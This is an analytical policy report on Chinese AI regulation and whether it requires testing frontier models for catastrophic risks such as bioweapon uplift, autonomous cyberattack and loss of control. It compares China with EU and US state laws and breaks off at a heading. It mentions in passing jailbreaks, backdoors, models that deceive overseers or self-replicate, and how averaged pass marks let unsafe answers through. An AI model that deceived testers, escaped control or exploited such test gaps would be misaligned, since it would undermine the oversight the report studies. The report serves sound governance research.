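# Will China require catastrophic-risk testing of advanced AI models?

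## What would count as a binding requirement, and who could impose it

China has regulated generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other output on request, since August 2023. A company that wants to offer such a system to the Chinese public generally has to register it with the state and pass a security assessment first. The assessment mostly covers whether the model produces material that Chinese law prohibits or that officials consider harmful. Advanced models might also run cyberattacks with little human help, escape their developers' control, or help someone build a biological weapon. It is an open question whether China will require developers to test for these dangers before release.

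By mid-2026, China had not required catastrophic-risk testing of advanced AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the country's rules and found that they mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. It urged regulators to start requiring catastrophic-risk evaluations. A general AI law could impose such a requirement. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, but no official draft had appeared by mid-2026. A growing number of official documents name catastrophic dangers without obliging anyone to test for them.

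The answer depends largely on what "require" means. In this report, a binding requirement is a legal duty that specifies who must do what, with a penalty or a blocked release if they do not comply.

### Catastrophic risk, and a test for it

Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties or very large economic damage. This could happen through misuse or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They note that this is consistent with the most severe tier of China's natural disaster relief plan and the definition in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI.

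A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause such a catastrophe, with testers making a serious effort to draw the ability out. Some evaluations are sets of questions that test dangerous knowledge. Others give the model a multi-step task and let it use software tools. The most expensive are "uplift" studies, which measure how much further people get with the model than with the tools they already have.

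The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, has run a test of roughly this sort. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen Chinese code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Among other things, it measured how often people with no professional training could get complete attack code out of a model. It rated two of the fifteen as high risk. The measure is close to an uplift study because it tests what a novice can do with the model's help. But CAICT published the results in a research report, and the test was not a condition of release.

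A content-safety test, by contrast, checks whether a model produces prohibited or harmful output, so a model can pass by refusing requests while keeping every dangerous ability it has. Officials who announce a "safety" test may mean either kind. In July 2026, for example, a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark covering 31 risks. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will include "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, which are relevant to misuse, but none of the six dimensions is a dangerous capability.

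### The agencies

China has no single AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, comes closest. It led the writing of most AI-specific rules and runs the registration and security assessments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes the AI industry and helps write the industry's standards and ethics rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, supports the building of AI infrastructure.

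TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts technical standards and guidance, some of it under the CAC's direction, but cannot order companies to do anything. Its guidance includes the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest edition of a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails (央广网, the website of China National Radio, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). These are gaps in ordinary security testing, which is more basic than testing for bioweapons risks.

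### From statute to guidance

The strongest instrument is a law passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets between the annual sessions. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the procedure. The Standing Committee normally publishes a draft for at least 30 days of comment, adopts it by simple majority, and sends it to the President to sign. If members put off deliberation for two years because they disagree about whether a bill is necessary or feasible, the leadership may end the process. A law could create a duty to test, choose the agency in charge, set the penalties, and cover models that are never released. It could also order a ministry to write the technical details, and the ministry would then have one year to do so.

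The next option is an administrative regulation, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues and the Premier signs. The State Council can use a regulation to implement a law or to address matters within its own constitutional powers, so it need not wait for an AI law. It can also decide to skip public comment. Because a regulation overrides any ministry's rules, it is the natural choice for a duty that several ministries would have to enforce together.

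Most of China's AI rules are departmental rules, which rank one level lower. They are issued by a ministry or similar agency, signed by its head, and bind companies. The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI are the main example. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, departmental rules must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and they may not add to anyone's obligations without that basis. A CAC rule on catastrophic-risk testing would therefore need such a basis. The State Council can also alter or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate.

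A CAC rule might also need another department to sign it. Under Article 92, a matter that falls within the powers of two or more departments requires a State Council regulation or a joint rule. Testing whether a chatbot insults the leadership is plainly within the CAC's powers, but that is much less clear for testing whether a model can help with a pathogen or whether it behaves safely on a company's own servers. For those tests, a joint rule looks more likely than the CAC acting alone.

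The 2023 revision of the Legislation Law made clear that other bodies may also issue such rules if a national law names them. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party entity with only a nominal state identity, which got its rulemaking power from the Cryptography Law. A future AI law could presumably give a new safety agency the same power.

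The notices, opinions and guidelines that Chinese lawyers call normative documents sit below the rules, and the Legislation Law does not include them in its ranking. They can tell officials how to apply an existing duty, and companies that will soon need the regulator's approval have reason to take them seriously. But if a formal rule cannot add obligations without a legal basis, a notice can hardly do so. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" among the risks. This is close to catastrophic-risk testing, but the guidelines as described ask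 developers to improve an ability without requiring them to pass a test.

Standards are a separate kind of instrument, and a mandatory national standard (a "GB" standard) binds more firmly than any notice. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) provides for GB standards where they are needed to protect human health, the safety of life and property, or national security, grounds that would easily cover catastrophic risk. Nobody may sell or provide a product or service that falls short of a GB standard. A company that does so faces civil liability, a mark on its credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution.

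Article 8 of the *强制性国家标准管理办法* (measures on mandatory national standards), issued in 2020 by the market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, requires every GB standard to have a named supervising department that can punish violations under an existing law, regulation or rule. A GB standard can therefore set the technical requirements, but the penalties must come from a separate legal instrument. China has already used this arrangement for AI. The 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content created the duty to label, and GB 45438-2025 specifies how.

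China's recommended national standards, which carry the code "GB/T", can bind companies in practice even though the state only encourages their use. A company that publicly declares that it follows one is liable in civil law if its product doesn't meet the standard. More importantly, a regulator can use the standard to judge whether a company has met some other duty. The current content-safety test works this way. Its standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues describe its checks as steps that a provider must pass before offering a model to the public.

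TC260's own guides and frameworks rank lowest in legal force. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called Framework 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, even though it is not mandatory. Wen added that following it may win users' trust, in a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This puts some pressure on companies, but a company that ignored the framework would break no law, and no regulator could block a release based on the framework alone.

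### Five questions, and how other governments answer them

An instrument's rank shows whether it can bind. It does not show whether a particular text would make anyone test for catastrophic capabilities. Five questions help with that:

1. Is there a legal duty?
2. Does it name catastrophic risks?
3. Does it specify how to test?
4. Does a bad result have consequences?
5. Does it reach open-weight models and models used only inside the company?

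An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it back once it is released, so testing it after release is too late. A model that its developer uses internally may be powerful for months before any rule about public services applies to it.

The European Union and three American states have already passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but the laws differ. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, among other duties, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one accepted way to comply. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. In the table, "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

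| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty? | Yes, under the Act; the Code is one way to comply | Yes; fines up to $1 million per violation | Yes, from 2027; up to $3 million for repeat violations | Yes, from 2027 |
| Names catastrophic risks? | Yes: CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Yes: CBRN, cyberattack, evading the developer's control | Yes: misuse and loss of control | Yes, in similar terms |
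| Specifies how to test? | Partly: sets risk tiers and trigger points, company picks the tests | No: company describes its own | No: company describes its own in detail | No: adds a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Consequences of a bad result? | Company must make a go/no-go decision | Those in the company's own plan | Those in the company's own plan | Those in the company's own plan, with an auditor |
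| Open-weight and internal models? | Decisions cover development, release and use | Every large frontier developer, internal use included | Nearly the same text as SB 53 | Large frontier developers |

The European rules come closest to making a model's release depend on a test result. Measure 4.2 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), commits signatories to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. However, each company makes that decision itself, using risk tiers it has defined.

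California's law requires a large developer to publish a plan for how it will assess dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, and then to follow that plan. A developer can be fined for breaking its plan, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking it. New York copied most of this. Illinois added an audit requirement, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes its law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can catch a company that skips its own tests, but can do less about tests that were poor to begin with.

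One document can serve several governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's plan under the Californian law and its answer to the European Code. These rules therefore depend heavily on the quality of companies' plans. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve plans against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which a go/no-go decision requires. Companies can also rewrite their plans. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

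A Chinese copy of SB 53 would therefore legally require companies to write a plan and follow it. It would make testing mandatory only to the extent that the plans committed companies to real tests. China would be starting from very little. METR, an American evaluation group, surveyed twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and none came from a mainland Chinese developer.

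But in China, unlike in the other four, a regulator already sets a test that a model must pass before the public can use it. The test has numerical pass marks and covers content safety rather than catastrophic risk. If the CAC added dangerous-capability tests to the same procedure, the Chinese requirement would be stricter in form than anything in the table, at least for models that go through registration.

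## What the law now requires before a model reaches the public

A Beijing company that has trained a large language model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot with built-in search must complete two filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. It must file its algorithms with the central office and register the generative service with the provincial office. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), calls this "dual filing".

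### The two filings

Algorithm filing, the older procedure, began in 2022 with departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news feed or search results. According to Legal 500, the worry was that such algorithms could manipulate opinion without transparency or accountability. Departmental rules from 2023 on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes, cloned voices and other synthetic media) required security assessments from services that have to file.

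The Interim Measures of 2023, also a departmental rule, extended regulation to generative AI. The CAC issued them with six other departments. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, according to AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

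It isn't entirely clear which algorithm goes to which office. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a product's search and ranking algorithms go to the central CAC, and its generative model goes to the provincial office. But they also write that generative algorithms need algorithm filing, which fits Article 17 better. A cautious company would presumably file everything.

Across the two filings, the company must disclose how it manages risk, protects data, keeps records, moderates content and provides for human oversight. It must also submit technical documentation, a description of how transparent and explainable the system is, and assessments of its robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. The filings could easily include the results of dangerous-capability tests, but the cybersecurity assessment currently presumably covers whether outsiders can attack the system, not whether the system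 can help someone attack a power grid.

Article 17 makes the provider responsible for the security assessment. To pass, according to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard supplies the test questions and pass marks. Regulators can also inspect providers, who must then explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms and give inspectors technical help under Article 19.

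Filing a model in Beijing now takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city's internet office has begun giving companies one-on-one guidance. By late February 2026, 216 models had completed filing there, more than anywhere else in the country.

Registration is formally a filing rather than a licence, and Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals separately with activities that need a permit. In practice, a company can hardly launch without registering. A live product must display its model name and registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and the CAC can take down a service that has no number. The Interim Measures contain no grounds for refusing a registration, no deadline for a decision and no appeal, so an official who is unhappy with a model can withhold the number, and the company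 has little written law it can use to challenge this.

The CAC could probably use this discretion to ask a developer for the results of a bioweapons or cyberattack test during registration, and the developer would have good reason to comply. But the developer would have no legal duty to test. Such requests could also differ from one company to the next, and outsiders might never hear about them.

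China had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026. The CAC added 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Another 530 applications had gone through a lighter local procedure for products that call another provider's registered model through a programming interface (an API).

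Foreign companies can complete registration, although Yin and colleagues say the CAC tends to be more cautious when reviewing products that rely on foreign software or servers. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services running on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, had completed registration, according to *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Models that never have to register

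Whether a model must be registered depends on who can use it. Even a mediocre chatbot has to go through the procedure if anyone in China can open it, but a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself does not if only its developer's engineers use it. Under Article 2, the Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

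A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for a year without contacting the CAC, and much of the risk of losing control of the model would arise during that year. The exemption ends once the company sells access to the public, because Article 22 counts anyone who provides a service through an API as a provider. It is less clear whether the exemption covers supplying a model to a handful of corporate clients.

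Open-weight models are a harder case, and a more important one in China, where several leading developers publish their weights. The Interim Measures regulate services, and a model that people download and run themselves is not clearly a service. In an article in *Science*, the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote that Chinese regulation exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, they also said that misuse of open models could pose "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with the most advanced ones.

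On this reading, Moonshot AI has to register its public chatbot but doesn't have to register before publishing the weights of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July 2026. Anyone who then builds a public service for Chinese users on those weights has to register that service, but someone who downloads them to plan an attack won't register.

The exemption for weights has less support in the text than the one for internal research, because Article 2 exempts research and internal use but does not mention open-source release. The phone registrations show that a model can count as a public service even when it runs entirely on the user's device, which means the company has shipped the weights to the user in some form. The CAC could perhaps argue that posting weights for anyone to download also provides a service to the public, though it does not seem to have done so.

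### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

Since January 2026, a statute, the amended Cybersecurity Law, has also covered AI. Under its new Article 20, the state will support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight.

All of these are tasks for the government. The article sits in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China concluded that it creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not address the use of AI for cyberattacks. Legal 500 gives it more weight, treating it as a legislative basis for later AI rules. Both readings seem right. No company can breach Article 20, but it would help a ministry argue that a new testing rule has the necessary basis in higher law.

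### Ethics review as a partial requirement

The ethics review rules come closer to a testing duty, because they apply to research. MIIT and nine other agencies issued them on a trial basis in early April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) has a full translation. The rules cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They can apply to a model even if it is never released to the public.

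The project leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data, intended uses and "testing and evaluation methods", and includes an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to consider it under the general procedure, and they normally have 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. The committee reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or terminate them.

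The committee examines six things, including whether the system is controllable and trustworthy. Members ask whether it stays robust in extreme situations, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies. No other binding text in China comes as close to addressing loss of control. But a committee can answer these questions from paperwork alone. The measures do not require anyone to check whether the model would deceive its overseers or copy itself to another server, and the applicant chooses the tests. The measures also do not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, although a committee could treat them as risks to life or public order.

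Three kinds of project also need a second review, by experts whom a ministry or provincial government convenes:

- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks

The experts have 30 days to respond, and follow-up reviews come at least every six months.

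Whether the last item covers an advanced AI agent depends on the setting the developer built it for, even though the item sounds as if it was written with such agents in mind. A system that steers vehicles or doses patients would clearly qualify, but a general-purpose model that can act on its own for days might not if nobody designed it for a dangerous setting. The item on public opinion fits general-purpose models better, since almost any capable language model could influence opinion.

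Under Article 26, expert review may be unnecessary for a project that already goes through registration or a similar procedure that checks ethical compliance. MIIT says in its explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), that this reduces the burden on companies. The best-known Chinese chatbots can probably skip expert review because they are already registered, even though that registration mostly concerns content. Read literally, the measures might require expert review for a powerful model that its developer does not release, but not for the same model behind a public chatbot. It is unclear whether provincial officials will read them that way.

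It is also somewhat unclear who needs a committee. The draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Geopolitechs concludes that every company, university and institute engaged in AI development must have one. But the new measures refer back to Article 4 of the general science ethics rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which requires a committee only if an organisation's research touches on "ethically sensitive" fields, so a developer could try to argue that its work does not.

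The measures also rank lower in law than their title suggests. The 2023 ethics rules carry an ordinary ministry document number, and MIIT says that the ten agencies "printed and distributed" the 2026 measures, the usual phrase for a notice. Both are therefore probably normative documents rather than departmental rules. The 2026 measures set no penalties. Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes, so a regulator could fine a company for a careless review only by finding a provision in those statutes that the company had broken.

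Implementation has only started. In May 2026 MIIT launched a pilot program for AI ethics review, which will begin in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The program reportedly responds to concerns about algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. CAICT and another government-linked institute plan standards for ethics risk assessment and for reviewers' skills. Wei Yiming, who chairs MIIT's expert committee on ethics, wants to turn the principles into measurable indicators, and gave explainability, fairness monitoring and deepfake detection as examples (Zhu, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, 2026).

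Still, this may be the easiest of the existing rules to extend. MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology can change the list of projects that need expert review whenever they see fit. If they added models that might help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, outside experts would have to review that work early, even inside companies. The ministries would then have to decide what tests the experts should demand.

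### AI agents

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are formally "implementation opinions" from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) calls them the first Chinese document to treat agents systematically as a distinct subject of governance. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. Users are to keep the final say over what an agent does, and a national platform will give agents digital identities so officials can trace them.

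Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes guidelines that are not yet regulations. Much of their content is a plan for later rules. They are also partly meant to promote adoption, with a target of 70% across major industries by 2027.

Recall would be useful to a regulator if an agent turned out to be dangerous after release, provided the agent ran on its developer's servers. But the opinions sort agents by the sector that uses them, so a hospital's scheduling agent might face more scrutiny than a general coding agent that is good at breaking into networks.

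In July 2026 the national standards administration put the promised mandatory standard, *Basic Requirements for Agent Application Security*, on its drafting plan, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry bulletin. It could become China's first set of compulsory safety requirements for autonomous AI. A 90-page TC260 report on agents, published that spring, may indicate what the standard will contain. According to AI Safety in China, the report covers eleven threats and concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A standard along these lines would test whether an agent is secure and stays within its permissions, but could easily leave out testing whether the underlying model can help build a weapon.

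### Human-like companions

The rules on AI companions are narrow, but they show how quickly the CAC can act on a new danger. It published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They are departmental rules and cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, need parental consent for users under 14, and must step in when a user appears to be at risk of suicide.

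Yin and colleagues say that a companion service that reaches a threshold such as one million registered users must undergo a security assessment, and that app stores must check compliance before listing it. So China already uses a measurable threshold to trigger an assessment for a danger that goes beyond banned content. A rule on catastrophic risk could take the same form, with a threshold based on computing power or capability instead of users. The comparison is limited because emotional dependence grows with the number of users, while a single user with a sufficiently capable model might cause a catastrophe.

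The draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user was in danger, which companies would have found hard to do. The final text softened this, requiring them to take "necessary intervention measures" and get in touch with a guardian or emergency contact.

### What regulators have punished

In late 2025 the CAC was focusing on abuses such as AI impersonation, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). The CAC expanded enforcement in April 2026 with a national campaign against what it called chaos in AI applications. The first phase targeted providers that had not registered their models, platforms with weak security and content filters, the poisoning of training data, and missing labels on AI-generated material.

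The CAC published the results on 6 July, and Merits & Tree summarised them. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over six million pieces of illegal content, acted against about 26,000 accounts and taken down nine open-source datasets. The product count is about ten times the number of services and applications on the two registers at the end of April, so most of these products had probably never registered, and many people seem to have been ignoring the rules.

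The usual remedies are removal and correction. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise a company publicly or order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Yin and colleagues report that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic material that the service generated.

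Companies also changed their systems during the campaign. Huawei's app store began checking for registrations and labels, and Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, reported detecting and blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its models. Only this last item in the summary has a clear link to catastrophic misuse, and it involves monitoring users after release, not testing what a model can do beforehand.

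The second phase of the campaign covers false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and organised fake accounts. Neither phase's list of breaches includes failing to test for dangerous capabilities. The campaign does show that the CAC can enforce a pre-release requirement across thousands of products once that requirement exists.

### The five questions applied

| | Interim Measures | Ethics review | Agent opinions | Companion rules | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 |
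|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Departmental rule | Probably a normative document | Normative document | Departmental rule | Statute |
| Legal duty? | Yes | Yes, but penalties depend on other laws | Not yet | Yes | Only for the state |
| Names catastrophic risks? | No | No, but it covers controllability | Partly: "operational loss of control" | No | No |
| Specifies how to test? | For content, through a recommended standard | No: applicant describes its own methods | No: a mandatory standard is planned | Not for dangerous capabilities | No |
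| Consequences of a bad result? | No registration, or suspension | Committee can reject or stop a project | Recall planned in high-risk sectors | App stores can refuse to list it | None |
| Open-weight and internal models? | Internal use exempt; weights apparently too | Yes, at the research stage | Unclear | No, only public services | No specific duty |

A company could comply with all of these rules and still release a model that nobody had tested for whether it could help someone misuse a pathogen. Unlike California's law, the rules in the table don't require developers to say publicly how they assess catastrophic risks.

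Some of these gaps could be closed without a new law. A revised standard or a longer list of projects for expert review could cover catastrophic risks and methods of testing for them. Internal models are harder for the CAC to reach, because the seven departments that issued the Interim Measures would have to rewrite Article 2 or add a separate rule.

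## What the official content-safety test measures

Companies carry out the security assessment for registration according to a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks, explains how to check training data and a model's answers for them, and sets numerical pass marks for the main checks. None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, and the standard has no clause on weapons, cyberattacks by the model, or models that deceive people or copy themselves.

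Some of the companies that must pass the test helped write it. The drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, along with universities, China's national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### The 31 risks

Each company builds its own bank of test questions. The standard sorts the risks into five categories and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

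| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Must the refusal test cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 | No |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 | No |
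| Falling short in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 | No |

Politics and discrimination get the most attention in the standard. Companies also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting bad content, which they must update every week. The library only has to cover the 17 risks in those two categories, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Bit Wise concluded in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, based on a 2024 draft, that political censorship was the standard's central concern.

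Both risks in the category on sensitive services concern bad answers, although the category sounds closer to catastrophic risk because it covers AI in critical infrastructure, automatic control and medicine. A model would fail under this heading if it gave a power station's operator wildly wrong advice, but not if it gave an intruder accurate advice on shutting the station down.

### Checking the data and the answers

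The checks start before training. A company samples each data source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the material contains illegal or harmful content, the company may not use that source. Illegal or harmful content mainly means the 29 risks outside the sensitive-services category. The company then filters all the data it has kept and samples the result.

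To test the model's answers, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update every month. The bank must cover every language and medium the service supports. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with the smallest permitted bank can divide the other 870 among the risks as it likes.

Staff put a random sample of the questions to the model and judge the answers by hand. Software, such as keyword filters and classifier models, judges a sample of at least the same size. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, so a polite refusal normally passes. The company tests the model's raw output, before any filter has changed it, so adding a filter can't help a model pass.

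Two more tests measure refusals. One uses at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other uses at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model that refused to discuss politics at all would therefore fail the second test.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium | 96% acceptable |
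| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to Bit Wise. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, has advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. The authorities also get access to a model before its release and run their own tests, which may differ from the standard's. Those tests could already include questions about weapons, though the standard doesn't require such questions.

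### Where dangerous capabilities might fit

A careful company could choose to include weapons questions under the existing headings. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as endangering national security, as harming someone's health, or as "other content prohibited by laws". The terrorism clause fits less well because it covers promoting terrorism, which a purely technical laboratory protocol doesn't do. But a question bank with no weapons questions would still comply.

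The cybersecurity clauses are about protecting the model and its data from attackers. Companies must audit their code and open-source components for vulnerabilities, inspect the model for backdoors, and monitor users' input for injection attacks and data theft. No clause requires them to test whether the model could attack anyone else. The standard covers false and inaccurate content, but not whether a model misleads the people testing it.

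The standard's predecessor, a 2024 TC260 technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), went further, at least in words. It told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the danger of people using AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

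A company could get full marks under TC260-003 without checking for any of the long-term dangers in this passage. The passage appeared in chapter 4, which contained general provisions, while the assessment companies had to submit covered chapters 5 to 8. Those chapters dealt with the same 31 risks as the current standard, with nearly the same question banks and pass marks.

Less than three months later, the May 2024 draft of the national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), replaced the passage with an overview of problems that AI services "currently face", such as cybersecurity and the protection of personal information. The passage is also absent from the final version. AI Safety in China concluded that the standard deals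 with the risks of models already in use rather than emerging ones.

The deletion made little difference to actual testing, but it is some evidence of what the drafters considered urgent. They may have deleted the passage because assessors can hardly grade a company on its caution, though they could have had assessors check how a company handles long-term risks by reading its technical plans. The final standard does this for other vague duties, such as improving the accuracy of answers.

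### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company samples 1,000 questions, 20 of which concern weapons. The model answers all 20 with usable instructions and answers the other 980 correctly. It scores 98%, and because the pass mark is 90%, it could get another 80 questions wrong and still pass.

The minimums for each risk do not prevent this, because they apply to the number of questions the company must write rather than the number the model must get right. Weapons have no minimum because they are not a listed risk.

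The test provides little protection even against the risks it lists. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail every question on four such risks and still reach 90% if it made no other mistakes.

A model can also pass the refusal test, which is stricter, while answering every question about weapons. Suppose the company treats weapons as prohibited content and includes the minimum of 20 weapons questions in a bank of 500. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. If the model answered all 12 and refused everything else, its refusal rate would be 96%, above the 95% the standard requires but below the 97% that NetEase recommends. A more demanding provincial office might therefore reject this model even though it meets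 the written standard.

The example is extreme, but real models can also refuse unevenly across subjects. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most malicious questions about cyberattacks but answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models in the comparison. An average across subjects would hide this kind of difference.

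Adding a separate minimum score for each risk would be easy and would solve the arithmetic problem, but the test would still not measure dangerous capabilities.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation differs

#### Refusal and ability

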